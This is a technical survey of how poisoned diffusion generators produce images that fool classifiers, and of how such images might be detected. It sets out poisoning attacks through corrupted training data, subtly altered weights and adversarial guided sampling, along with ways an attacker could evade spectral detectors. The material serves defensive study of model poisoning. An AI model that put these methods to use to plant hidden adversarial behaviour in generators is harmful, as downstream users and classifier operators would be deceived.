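# Detecting classifier-fooling images made by poisoned generative models

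## The detection problem and its basic terms

A poisoned image generator makes pictures that look right to people but that an image classifier, a program that names what a picture shows, gets wrong. Somebody has tampered with the generator or the data it learned from, and a person using it normally can receive the misleading pictures. Beerens, Higham and Higham (2024) built one for handwritten digits. Their paper, *Deceptive Diffusion*, lists "finding computable signatures with which to identify this new type of threat" as an open problem. A computable signature would be a number that can be calculated from the pictures or the generator and that tends to differ when poisoning is present. Whether one exists depends a good deal on what one wants to identify and what is available to calculate it from.

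### Classifiers, boundaries and perturbations

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits that Beerens and colleagues used, has images of 28 × 28 pixels with values between 0 and 1, so each image is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. A classifier $f$ assigns one of $K$ labels to every point of that space, dividing it into regions, ten for the ten digits. The decision boundary is where the regions meet. A small change in the right direction is enough to give an image close to the boundary a different label.

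That push is a perturbation, a small change to an existing image, usually limited in size by a norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the old image and the new one. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that hardly perceptible perturbations could make a neural network mislabel an image. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an explanation that applies even to a very simple classifier, one that tells 3s from 7s by computing $w^\top x + b$, a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, and checking the sign. The classifier's boundary is the flat surface where the result is zero.

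If an attacker can change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, the most damaging choice is to change every pixel by exactly $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight. This shifts the weighted sum by $\epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$, which is $\epsilon$ times the total of the absolute weights and grows with the number of pixels. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, this attack raised the error rate on 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. Random noise of the same size shifts the sum far less, because its contributions cancel on average.

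A change of a quarter of the brightness range is visible, though people can still read the digits. In photographs, which have many more pixels, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the output of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, with $\epsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. Beerens and colleagues allowed perturbations of L2 size up to 2, which would be about 0.07 per pixel if spread evenly over a digit.

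In a deep network, all the layers but the last turn an image into a shorter list of numbers, called its features, and the last layer turns the features into a label. The digit classifier of Beerens and colleagues has 128 features. Szegedy and colleagues found that single features carry no more meaning than random combinations of them, so it makes more sense to measure distances and directions in the whole feature space than to look for one telltale feature. These distances don't always match how different images look to people. Two images that look identical can be far apart in feature space if one of them is adversarial, which makes features less suitable as a model of human vision but useful for detection.

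### Adversarial images without an original

Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, wrote down two definitions that are worth keeping apart. Let $o(x)$ be the label that a human reader gives to image $x$. A perturbation-based adversarial image lies within $\epsilon$ of some known image $x'$ which the classifier reads correctly, and satisfies

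$$f(x') = o(x') = o(x) \neq f(x).$$

An unrestricted adversarial image only has to satisfy $o(x) \neq f(x)$. Images from a poisoned generator belong to this wider class. The generator produces them from scratch, so there is no original image against which to measure a perturbation.

The wider definition also covers every unintended mistake a classifier makes. For finding poisoning, it is better to define an adversarial image as one that a person classifies correctly but a given classifier, called the target classifier, misclassifies *because someone arranged it*. However, $f$ and $o$ do not show whether anyone arranged the error, which causes problems later.

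Checking the part of the definition that depends on human judgment takes work. Song and colleagues showed each picture to five paid workers and took the majority vote. Beerens and colleagues print grids of sample digits and let readers judge, so they calculate misreading rates by comparing the classifier's answer with the label they requested from the generator rather than a human reader's label. This is probably a minor problem for MNIST digits.

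An alternative to detection is to harden the classifier, typically by training it on perturbed images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the results for 30 hardened classifiers on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They average 46.69% accuracy under a standard attack that changes each pixel by at most 4/255, and 73.12% on clean images, about 8.5 points below ordinary models of the same or closely related design. The average includes models from 2019 onwards, so the best do better, but hardening is still far from solving the problem. It is also designed for small perturbations. Song and colleagues generated digits from scratch to fool a classifier that had a mathematical guarantee against perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel, and crowd workers recognised the intended digit in 88.8% of the pictures that the classifier misread. This did not violate the guarantee, which covered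 only small changes to existing images, because the generated digits need not be close to any existing image.

### How a diffusion model learns and draws

The generator in most of this work is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and then makes new ones by applying the same process to pure noise. Beerens and colleagues followed the version in Ho, Jain and Abbeel's *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020).

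Training begins by spoiling images. Starting from a training image $x_0$, each step shrinks the current image slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\, \epsilon_t .$$

The numbers $\alpha_t$ lie just below 1, and $\epsilon_t$ is now fresh random noise rather than the size of a perturbation. One does not have to take the steps one at a time. Higham, Higham and Grindrod (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, derive the shortcut from the fact that independent Gaussians add up to a Gaussian whose variance is the sum of theirs. Over two steps, the older noise has variance $\alpha_t(1-\alpha_{t-1})$ after shrinking and the newer noise has $1-\alpha_t$, which together make $1-\alpha_t\alpha_{t-1}$. The same cancellation repeats at every further step. With $\bar\alpha_t$ for the product $\alpha_1 \alpha_2 \cdots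 \alpha_t$, a single jump from the clean image to step $t$ is therefore

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon .$$

Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with $1-\alpha_t$ rising from 0.0001 to 0.02. By the last step, the weight on the original image, $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, has dropped to roughly 0.006, so the image is almost entirely noise.

A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$, whose adjustable weights are $\theta$, then learns to estimate the noise in a spoiled image. The training loop picks an image, a step $t$ and a noise sample at random, makes the jump, and nudges $\theta$ to reduce the squared error

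$$\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) - \epsilon \rVert^2 ,$$

where $x_t$ is the spoiled image that the jump produced and $\epsilon$ is the noise that went into it.

To draw a new picture, the program fills an image with noise and counts $t$ down from the last step to the first. At each step the network estimates the noise, and the program subtracts a scaled part of that estimate, rescales the result and, except at the end, adds a little fresh noise. Because of this fresh noise, the same starting image can lead to quite different digits, as Higham and colleagues show with nine runs. DDIM, a deterministic variant, adds no fresh noise, so the same start always gives the same picture. To get a particular digit or object, the user supplies a label or a text prompt, which the network receives along with $t$. Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image generator, first compresses images with a separate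 network and runs the noising and denoising on the compressed version, as *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes.

The squared error does not involve a classifier. It trains the network to restore its training images, including any perturbations they carry. Beerens and colleagues poisoned their generator by training it on perturbed images. Beerens and Higham (2025), in *Embedding Hidden Adversarial Capabilities in Pre-Trained Diffusion Models*, instead adjusted the weights of a generator that had already been trained.

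### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Formally, a signature is a function $s$ that turns an image into a number, together with a threshold $\tau$. The detector flags $x$ when $s(x) \geq \tau$. Two rates describe how well it does:

$$\mathrm{TPR}(\tau) = P(s(x) \geq \tau \mid x \text{ adversarial}), \qquad \mathrm{FPR}(\tau) = P(s(x) \geq \tau \mid x \text{ clean}).$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of adversarial images that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean images that it flags. Raising the threshold $\tau$ never increases either rate. The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR over all thresholds. The area under it, the AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the score is no better than chance.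 The same definitions apply when $s$ takes a batch of images or a generator as input, with the rates computed over batches or generators.

A detector with a high AUC can still raise too many false alarms to be useful. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are adversarial, and a detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. It catches 90 adversarial images but also flags 495 clean ones, so about five in six alarms are false. The rates also hold only for the kind of adversarial image in the test. Someone who knows $s$ can look for images that both fool the classifier and score low. A detector-aware test, in which the adversarial images come from someone who knows the detector, is therefore much better evidence than a test on images made without that knowledge.

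### Synthetic, adversarial, or from a poisoned generator

When people ask whether an image is suspect, they may mean whether it is synthetic, whether it is adversarial for a given classifier, or whether it came from a poisoned generator. The answers can differ for the same image. Beerens and colleagues had their poisoned generator draw 1,000 digits, and the classifier gave 93.6% of them a label other than the requested one. The other 64, which it labeled as requested, are synthetic and came from a poisoned generator, but are not adversarial for that classifier. An ordinary photograph perturbed by hand to fool the classifier is adversarial, but is neither synthetic nor from a poisoned generator.

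Detectors for synthetic images exist, but *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) shows that small perturbations can mislead an important family of them too. Even a perfect detector would be of little use to someone who asked for synthetic images, because it would flag images from clean and poisoned generators alike.

How strongly a misread image suggests poisoning depends on how often the classifier misreads a clean generator's output, and that rate varies widely. For the digits, the classifier misread 0.5% of the clean generator's images and 93.6% of the poisoned one's, so a misread digit is nearly 190 times as likely under poisoning. Beerens and Higham worked with Stable Diffusion and everyday objects. Their classifier recognised only 42% of the cassette players from the untouched generator, and 26% after they had tampered with it to spoil that class. A misread cassette player is therefore about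 1.3 times as likely under tampering (74% against 58%), which is almost no evidence. Some of those misreadings may also have happened because the generator drew a poor cassette player.

### What a defender may hold

Each detection method needs certain materials, and a defender who lacks them cannot run it, however good its published figures are.

- One image. This allows only scores computed from the image itself, unless the defender also has a classifier to run it through.
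- A batch of images from the same source. A weak bias that is invisible in one picture can add up over hundreds. The defender can also look for a trigger, a pattern that makes a tampered model behave as the attacker chose, if the pattern recurs in the output.
- The requested labels. With these and a classifier one can count disagreements, the plainest check of all. Without them somebody has to look at the pictures and label them.
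- The target classifier, with access to its features or just to its answers. A substitute may serve, since Szegedy and colleagues found that a perturbation made for one network can also fool another that learned from different images. Beerens and colleagues left open whether their generated digits carry over in this way.
- The generator's weights. The defender can then draw as many pictures as needed, for any label, and examine the network directly.
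- A clean reference: an untampered generator, or a set of its outputs. The 0.5% and the 58% above are figures of this kind. A reference also makes possible a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of images come from the same distribution, and the Fréchet distance (FID), which compares the means and covariances of their features.

Whoever runs the generator also sees the noise it starts from. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing defences by whether they inspect that noise, the model or the output. Inspecting the noise helps only against attacks that hide a trigger in it. Neither the paper's own attack nor the poisoned digit generator needs such a trigger.

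Aiken and colleagues also describe a possible victim, a user who downloads a generator from a public hosting site to make extra training images for a classifier, such as one for traffic signs. The generator inserts altered images into certain classes at a rate the attacker has chosen, and the classifier learns from them. Looking through the images offers little protection. *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which covers a related kind of poisoning, notes that the changes are barely visible and that nobody can inspect every image by hand. The user has the generator's weights, any number of batches and all the requested labels, but may not have the classifier, which does not exist until training is over.

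The operator of a moderation system, which sorts the pictures that strangers upload, is in nearly the reverse position. The operator has the target classifier and knows it thoroughly, but sees images one at a time, without a requested label or any knowledge of which generator, if any, produced them. Other people download a generator simply to make pictures, and they need to decide whether to trust the file. They have the weights, and if the file is presented as a copy of a well-known public model, they may be able to get the original as a clean reference.

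## How a poisoned generator produces classifier-fooling images

An attacker can poison the training images or the finished weights. In either case, the user runs the normal sampling code, so the generation process doesn't look unusual. Other attacks leave the generator clean and tamper with the sampling instead. They can produce similar pictures, but a defender would have to look for evidence in the sampling process rather than in the training images or weights.

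### Poisoned training data

The target classifier in the digit experiment is a small network modelled on LeNet, an early design for reading handwriting, and it classifies 99.02% of MNIST test images correctly. Beerens and colleagues attacked all 60,000 training images with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that most increases the classifier's error and pulls the image back whenever the total change exceeds a limit. Counting any wrong answer as a success, the attack succeeded on 51,918 images, or 86.5%.

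They trained a diffusion model on only those 51,918 images, with their original labels. A 3 that the classifier now mistook for an 8 was still labeled 3, so a person checking the set by eye would find that the labels match the images. The training didn't use the classifier's wrong answers, but every 3 that the generator learned from fooled the classifier.

The classifier misread 93.6% of the generated digits, with a sampling error of about 1.5 points either way, in a test of 100 new digits for each label. It read none of the 100 requested nines as a nine. The rate was 0.5% for the same kind of generator trained on clean images, which shows that the errors come from the poisoned data and not from diffusion itself. Beerens and colleagues describe the digits as new images rather than copies, but they do not report searching the training set for near-duplicates to rule out the possibility that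 the generator memorised some of its examples.

An attacker will often control only part of the training data. To imitate this, Beerens and colleagues trained more generators on sets in which they had replaced a fixed share of each class with perturbed versions. The last column below is a calculation for comparison. It assumes that the generator produces poisoned and clean digits in the same proportions as the training set, and that the classifier misreads 93.6% of the poisoned digits and 0.5% of the clean ones.

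| Training images perturbed | New digits misread | Expected from simple mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.8% | 19.1% |
| 40% | 35.4% | 37.7% |
| 60% | 53.8% | 56.4% |
| 80% | 72.8% | 75.0% |

The observed rates are two or three points lower each time, but they follow a nearly straight line. Beerens and colleagues find this reasonable if all training images carry equal weight. The pattern also suggests that the generator draws some fully adversarial digits and some clean ones, rather than blending the two and giving every digit a weakened perturbation. Blending would probably produce few errors at 20% and a steep rise later, because an image changes label only once it crosses the decision boundary. Misreading rates alone can't show which of these happened.

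Mixing poisoned images with clean ones makes a poisoned generator harder to detect. At 20% poisoning, the classifier still reads five digits in six as requested, so the generator can't usually be identified from a single image, and any batch average is mostly over harmless images. Beerens and colleagues tested no poisoned generators below 20%. If the linear trend continues down to 1%, the classifier would misread about 1.4% of the digits, against 0.5% for a clean generator, and telling the two generators apart reliably would take well over a thousand images from each.

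Traces of the poisoning could remain in the training set, if anyone kept it, and in the generator's outputs. The weights are a less promising place to look because this generator was trained from scratch, so there is no untampered original to compare them with. Even two clean generators will end up with different weights if they start from different random ones.

### Altered weights

Training a large generator from scratch is expensive, so most people download one instead. Beerens and Higham therefore started from Stable Diffusion v2. Their method, CRAFTed-Diffusion, generates images from a prompt such as "Photo of a tench" (a freshwater fish), runs them through the target classifier, and adjusts the weights of the generator's denoising network to make the classifier less confident in the correct label. The target classifier was Inception-v3, a standard network for labelling photographs.

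Two restrictions keep the pictures looking normal. The method uses corrections only from the later denoising steps, on the reasoning that the early steps determine shape and content while the later ones fill in detail. It also keeps the weights within a small fixed distance of their original values.

Beerens and Higham made ten poisoned generators, each targeting one class of Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and used each generator to produce 100 images per class. The table shows the share of images that Inception-v3 labelled correctly.

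| Requested class | Untouched generator | Generator tampered to spoil this class |
|---|---|---|
| Tench | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| English springer | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| Gas pump | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Cassette player | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Golf ball | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Garbage truck | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Church | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Chain saw | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Parachute | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| French horn | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The attack cut the classifier's accuracy almost to zero on generated images of tench, but by only two percentage points on French horns. The median fall across classes was 14 points, and tench and springers together accounted for more than 60% of the total fall. The tench result therefore shows what is possible, but an attack of this size typically has a much weaker effect. Beerens and Higham suggest that some classes would need larger changes to the generator's weights, which could lower image quality.

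They also conclude that the other nine classes remain largely unaffected, which is mostly right except for cassette players. The generator targeting chain saws cut accuracy on cassette players from 0.42 to 0.29. That drop was larger than the one it caused on chain saws and close to the one caused by the generator targeting cassette players. Inception-v3 already had low confidence on cassette player images, so perhaps almost any disturbance was enough to lower its accuracy.

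Beerens and Higham claim in their abstract that the misclassification "can be targeted to specific output classes". In work on adversarial images, a targeted attack normally means that the attacker chooses the *wrong* label, for example that every tench should pass for a golf ball. The published accuracies measure only how often the classifier got each requested class right, so they don't show which wrong labels it gave. The training objective lowers the classifier's confidence in the right label without naming another. Beerens and Higham therefore demonstrated only that an attacker can choose which class the classifier will misclassify. One danger they describe, a generator whose pictures of some category all set off a moderation system's "inappropriate" flag, would require the attacker to choose the wrong label too. Because the objective doesn't specify a wrong label, a defender can't count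 on seeing a surge of one particular wrong answer.

Inspecting the weights is more promising here because the untampered original is public. A defender can compare the two files, or give both generators the same starting noise and compare the pictures, which differ only slightly. Beerens and Higham also propose a benign use, in which a model's owner plants such misreadings as a watermark to prove ownership later. The owner would know which class and classifier to check, but someone who suspects tampering and knows neither has to search through the combinations.

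### Guided sampling from a clean generator

*AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues) leaves a pre-trained diffusion model unchanged. After each denoising step, it adds a small perturbation that pushes the partly denoised image towards misclassification, and the next denoising step smooths the result. The limit on each perturbation shrinks along with the noise, so the last ones are very small. In a test on faces generated from scratch, 99.1% of attempts fooled a gender classifier that had been hardened against perturbations.

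Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, objected that such perturbations disturb the denoising process and lower image quality. They derived their correction from the probabilities that the diffusion model itself works with. If $x_{t-1}$ is the result of an ordinary denoising step, their program replaces it with

$$x^{*}_{t-1} = x_{t-1} + s\,\sigma_t^2\, \nabla_{x_{t-1}} \log p_f(y_a \mid x_{t-1}).$$

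Here $y_a$ is a wrong label chosen by the attacker, and $p_f(y_a \mid x_{t-1})$ is the probability the classifier assigns to it. The gradient $\nabla$ points in the direction that increases this probability fastest, $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the fresh noise at that step, and $s$ sets the strength of the guidance. The program can also correct the starting noise after a full run and restart. This method succeeded 99.8% of the time against ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier. Dai and colleagues found that guidance achieves little in the early steps, when the image is still too noisy to classify. This fits with Beerens and Higham's decision to work on the later steps.

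Guided sampling leaves the generator file unchanged, and the attacker needs the classifier, or at least its gradients, each time an image is made. It therefore doesn't describe the threat to a victim who downloads a poisoned generator. But the operator of a moderation system may receive images made by any of these methods.

| | Poisoned data | Altered weights | Guided sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
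| Example | Beerens and colleagues | Beerens and Higham | Chen and colleagues; Dai and colleagues |
| What the attacker changes | Training images | Weights of a finished generator | Sampling procedure |
| When the attacker uses the classifier | Before training | While adjusting the weights | For every picture |
| Where traces could remain | Training set, outputs | Weights, outputs | Sampling code, outputs |

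Only the outputs appear in all three columns, which makes a signature computed from images attractive. But the outputs may differ, because guided sampling fits a correction to each image separately, while a poisoned generator has to store a general tendency in its weights and apply it to images that nobody has checked against the classifier. A detector that works on guided images may fail on images from a poisoned generator, or the reverse.

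### Why a denoiser learns perturbations

The digit experiment could have failed, because a diffusion model learns to remove noise and the perturbations look like noise to people.

The training objective is a squared error, and the guess with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the possible answers. Faced with a noisy image $x_t$, an ideal denoiser therefore estimates the mean of all the training images that could lie behind it. If each poisoned training image $x_0$ is an original digit $u$ plus a perturbation $\delta$, the estimate splits into two parts:

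$$\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t] = \mathbb{E}[u \mid x_t] + \mathbb{E}[\delta \mid x_t].$$

The second part is the poison's perturbations, which should be somewhat alike on similar digits because projected gradient descent computes each one from the classifier's response to the image. If they are, their mean given a very noisy $x_t$ is not zero, and the denoiser adds the perturbation along with the strokes. If the perturbations were instead random speckle unrelated to the digit, that mean would be close to zero, and the network could pick them up only in the last steps of sampling, when the speckle itself is visible.

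A denoiser that learned its training distribution perfectly would reproduce speckle too, since speckle would be part of that distribution. But real networks are limited, and they learn a recurring pattern much more easily than an arbitrary one.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, supplied evidence that perturbations do have such regularities, and that these are connected with the classes. They use "feature" broadly, for any function $\phi$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

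$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,\phi(x)\,] \geq \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0.$$

It is *robustly* useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y\,\phi(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature helps a classifier label ordinary images, but small perturbations can destroy or reverse the feature's correlation with the label. For example, a faint texture that people wouldn't notice but that occurs more often in pictures of dogs could be non-robust, while the outline of a dog's ear would be robust. Ordinary training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so the classifier will use both kinds of feature.

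The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training picture until a standard classifier gave it a different label, then relabelled the picture to match. A dog that the classifier now called a cat went into the new training set as a cat, so to a person the whole set looks mislabelled. They trained a fresh classifier on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It got 63.3% right when the wrong labels were random and 43.7% when they followed a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a cat. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original set gave 95.3%.

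The 43.7% figure is more surprising because the visible content of the images in that set consistently indicates the wrong class. The new classifier must have learned what it knows about real cats from perturbations on pictures of something else. So at least some perturbations consist of patterns that also occur in ordinary images of the class they imitate.

If the same is true of digits, a poisoned 3 that is classified as an 8 contains faint patterns typical of real 8s. These patterns recur across thousands of training images, so a denoiser can learn them just as it learns strokes. This is an inference, since Ilyas and colleagues trained classifiers rather than generators and did not use MNIST. It also explains less about CRAFTed-Diffusion, which uses the classifier to adjust the weights directly, without perturbed training images.

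Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, report a result that at first seems to contradict this. They built versions of CIFAR-10 that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, and trained networks on each version in four ways, including diffusion. They then measured how accurately a simple classifier could label the images from each network's internal features. Each score is a fraction of the accuracy that the same kind of training achieves on the original images. In the worst of the four cases, the robust version scored 0.791 and the non-robust version 0.307. The non-robust version did well only under ordinary classifier training. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to that kind of training.

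That test measures how useful a diffusion model's learned features are for classifying images, not whether the model's outputs contain the patterns. A generator can reproduce a faint texture accurately even if its internal features are not useful for classification, so both results can be true.

Evidence from larger generators is mixed. *CAT* (2025) reports that a generator that works on compressed images, as Stable Diffusion does, learned to reproduce the compressed form of an adversarial image about as well as that of a clean one. But the generator had trained on a single image until it memorised it, and the perturbation targeted the diffusion model, not a classifier. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025), which studies generators that add a trigger to their images, reports that fine-grained triggers that vary from image to image are hard for a diffusion model to learn reliably in fine-tuning. Adversarial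 perturbations share both properties, so the success with 28 × 28 digits may not carry over to large photographs.

### What this implies for a signature

The account of Ilyas and colleagues suggests that the faint patterns in a classifier-fooling picture of a 3 may be ones that normally occur in pictures of an 8. A score based only on unusual pixels could therefore miss them. A useful signature would have to compare the class indicated by the visible content with the class indicated by the faint patterns. If the defender has the label requested from the generator, it can stand in for the visible content. Otherwise, the defender might be able to use the output of a hardened classifier, which relies less on non-robust features.

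Adversarial images need not all fit this description. Ilyas and colleagues mention perturbations that Preetum Nakkiran designed not to transfer to other classifiers. A new classifier could learn nothing useful from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning weaknesses specific to one set of weights. Their patterns need not resemble anything in clean images, so a score computed from the image should detect them more easily. However, a substitute classifier would probably miss them because it has different weaknesses. The attack on the digits could exploit both kinds of weakness, and nobody has worked out how much it relied on each.

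The two kinds of feature may also overlap. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesizes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things that people do see, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. If so, a filter could not isolate the perturbation as a separate hidden pattern, and removing it would also damage the picture.

The denoising process may also remove some of the evidence. Chen and colleagues argue that it removes conspicuous adversarial noise but keeps the misleading effect. Tests of DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to a suspect image and then removes it with a clean diffusion model, offer some support. In tests by Dai and colleagues on ResNet-50, DiffPure cut the success rate of AutoAttack, a standard set of perturbation attacks, from 95.1% to 22.2%. It cut AdvDiff's rate from 99.8% to 41.6%, and that of an AdvDiff version that accepts any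 wrong label only from 99.5% to 75.2%. Adversarial images generated by a diffusion model can thus be harder to clean than those made by direct perturbation. If the outputs of poisoned generators behave similarly, a detector that relies on the difference between an image and its cleaned version will have a weaker signal.

### Other classifiers and direct tests

Many defenders will have only a substitute for the target classifier, so it matters whether the images fool other classifiers too. Neither poisoning experiment tested this. Beerens and colleagues used one digit classifier both to make the poison and to count the errors, and Beerens and Higham did the same with Inception-v3.

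Some transfer seems likely because classifiers that learn from similar data tend to pick up similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five other network designs on their relabelled pictures, and adversarial images from the original classifier most often fooled the designs that learned most from those pictures. Li and colleagues found that adversarial images transfer well between different designs with ordinary classifier training, but poorly to networks that learned without labels. A defender who wants a substitute should therefore probably choose a network with the same kind of training as the target. A network that learned without labels could be more useful as a second opinion, since the same image is less likely to fool both.

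The nearest figures come from guided sampling. Dai and colleagues made images to fool ResNet-50 and tested them on other classifiers. When the attack aimed for a chosen wrong label, 20.5% of the images also fooled the larger ResNet-152 and 14.9% fooled Inception-v3. When any wrong label counted, the rates rose to 52.0% and 42.7%. For images from their own implementation of AdvDiffuser, the rates were 18.3% and 20.0%. Another classifier, BEiT, misclassified 78% to 82% of the images from every diffusion attack they tried. Because this rate hardly changes with the attack, BEiT may have trouble with generated images in general. Leaving BEiT aside, a defender who relied on one of these classifiers as a substitute for ResNet-50 would miss roughly half of the images in the best case and more than four in five in the worst.

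Searches in October 2026 found no test of a detector on the outputs of either poisoned generator, and no independent replication of either experiment. Later work cites the digit result. For example, *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists it in a survey of related methods as a way to obtain adversarial images without guidance. The code for both attacks is public and MNIST is small, so at least the digit version would be easy to test. The error rates of existing detectors were measured on other kinds of adversarial image, and how far they apply to a poisoned generator is a matter of judgment.

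## Scores computed from the image alone

Some scores need only the image and a tool prepared in advance, such as a trained detector or a public image model. They would suit a user who has downloaded a generator but has no classifier yet, or a moderator who can't tell where an upload came from. Researchers designed most of them to detect either synthetic images or perturbed photographs. An image from a poisoned generator is synthetic and may also carry something like a perturbation, so both kinds of score are worth examining, although neither was meant for this threat.

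### Frequency traces

Any image is a sum of waves that differ in fineness and direction, and the discrete Fourier transform calculates how much of each wave the image contains. For an image $x$ of $M \times N$ pixels, the coefficient of the wave that repeats $u$ times down the image and $v$ times across it is

$$F(u,v) = \sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(m,n)\, e^{-2\pi i (um/M + vn/N)} .$$

The power $|F(u,v)|^2$ is large at low frequencies for smooth shading and at high frequencies for edges and fine texture. Averaging it over all directions gives a one-dimensional spectrum, a single curve of power against frequency. Durall and colleagues used this kind of spectrum to recognise generated images, according to *Image Generation Models* (2026).

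Generators leave traces in the spectrum because they build large images from smaller grids. Suppose a program doubles the length of a row of $N$ values $a(n)$ by inserting a zero after each value and then smoothing the result with a learned filter. If $A$ is the spectrum of the original row, the spectrum of the longer row before smoothing is

$$B(k) = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} a(n)\, e^{-2\pi i k (2n)/(2N)} = A(k \bmod N), \qquad k = 0, \dots, 2N-1 .$$

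$B$ contains two copies of the original spectrum, so the row's coarse content reappears at fine frequencies. An ideal filter would remove the extra copy, but a short learned filter usually leaves some of it. The largest coefficient in most images is $A(0)$, the total brightness. Its copy, at $k = N$, is a ripple that repeats every two pixels. Each further doubling stretches the existing ripple and can add a new one.

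*Beyond Spectral Peaks* (2025) describes peaks at periods of 4, 8 or 16 pixels. Subtracting a denoised version of the image removes most of the visible content and makes the peaks clearer. The pattern of peaks differs between generators, so a detector trained on one pattern may miss another.

Some of these traces depend on design choices. Chandrasegaran and colleagues, cited in *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), studied GANs, an older type of generator, whose images had an unusual fall-off in power at high frequencies. Most of the discrepancy disappeared when they replaced zero insertion in the last enlargement stage. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning* reports a different trace that remains after this change, a local rise in power at the very end of the spectrum. Durall and colleagues added a training penalty for images whose spectrum differs from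 that of real images, and an attacker who trains a poisoned generator could do the same.

The frequencies in a perturbation depend on the classifier. In the linear example of Goodfellow and colleagues, the most damaging perturbation is $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, so its frequencies are those of the sign pattern of the classifier's weights $w$. The perturbation is fine-grained if the signs alternate from pixel to pixel and coarse if they agree over large areas. The derivation therefore doesn't imply one frequency band for all classifiers. In a deep network, the most damaging direction also changes from image to image.

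A detector can still learn the frequencies that a particular attack tends to use. SpectralDefense does this with the Fourier coefficients of either the image or the target classifier's internal responses. *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds* (Lorenz, Durall and Keuper, 2024) compares SpectralDefense with its own detector. The version of SpectralDefense that used the classifier's responses was about 97% accurate on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while the image-only version was 95.5% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 83.3% on ImageNet. The image alone therefore seems to provide less usable frequency evidence when it is a large photograph, even when the detector has labelled examples of the attack to learn from. A diffusion model trained on perturbed images may also change those frequencies in the images it generates.

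### Compression and unfamiliar generators

Images rarely reach a moderator exactly as the generator produced them, because social media platforms resize and recompress them. JPEG compression saves space partly by rounding away fine detail, which holds many of the traces. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) tested five detectors of synthetic images on 20 sets, without retraining them for the compressed versions. The table gives balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on real and on generated images) in per cent, where guessing gives 50.

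| Detector | JPEG quality 100 | JPEG quality 70 | JPEG quality 30 | Reduced to half size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 74.7 | 73.2 | 64.8 | 71.2 |
| DRCT | 73.4 | 71.1 | 64.7 | 63.1 |
| DDA | 85.0 | 77.2 | 70.5 | 75.4 |
| GAPL | 91.3 | 85.8 | 74.7 | 92.7 |
| CuRe | 92.8 | 92.7 | 90.4 | 92.2 |

GAPL drops by more than 16 points under heavy compression but still performs well when images are halved in size, so a detector that is robust to one kind of processing can still fail under another. CuRe barely drops, but it is the paper's own method, and independent results would be more convincing.

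*TextRich* (2026) tested detectors on text-heavy pictures from GPT-Image-2. The best detector, NPR, lost more from JPEG compression than from either of the other two kinds of processing. In *DailyBench* (2026), the FPD detector still reached 73.8% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, 81.7% on FLUX.2 and 84.7% on Z-Image at JPEG quality 50. *Degradation-Consistent Paired Training for Robust AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that training on degraded copies brought gains of 15.7 to 17.9 points under JPEG compression across nine generators, with a loss of 0.9 points on untouched images.

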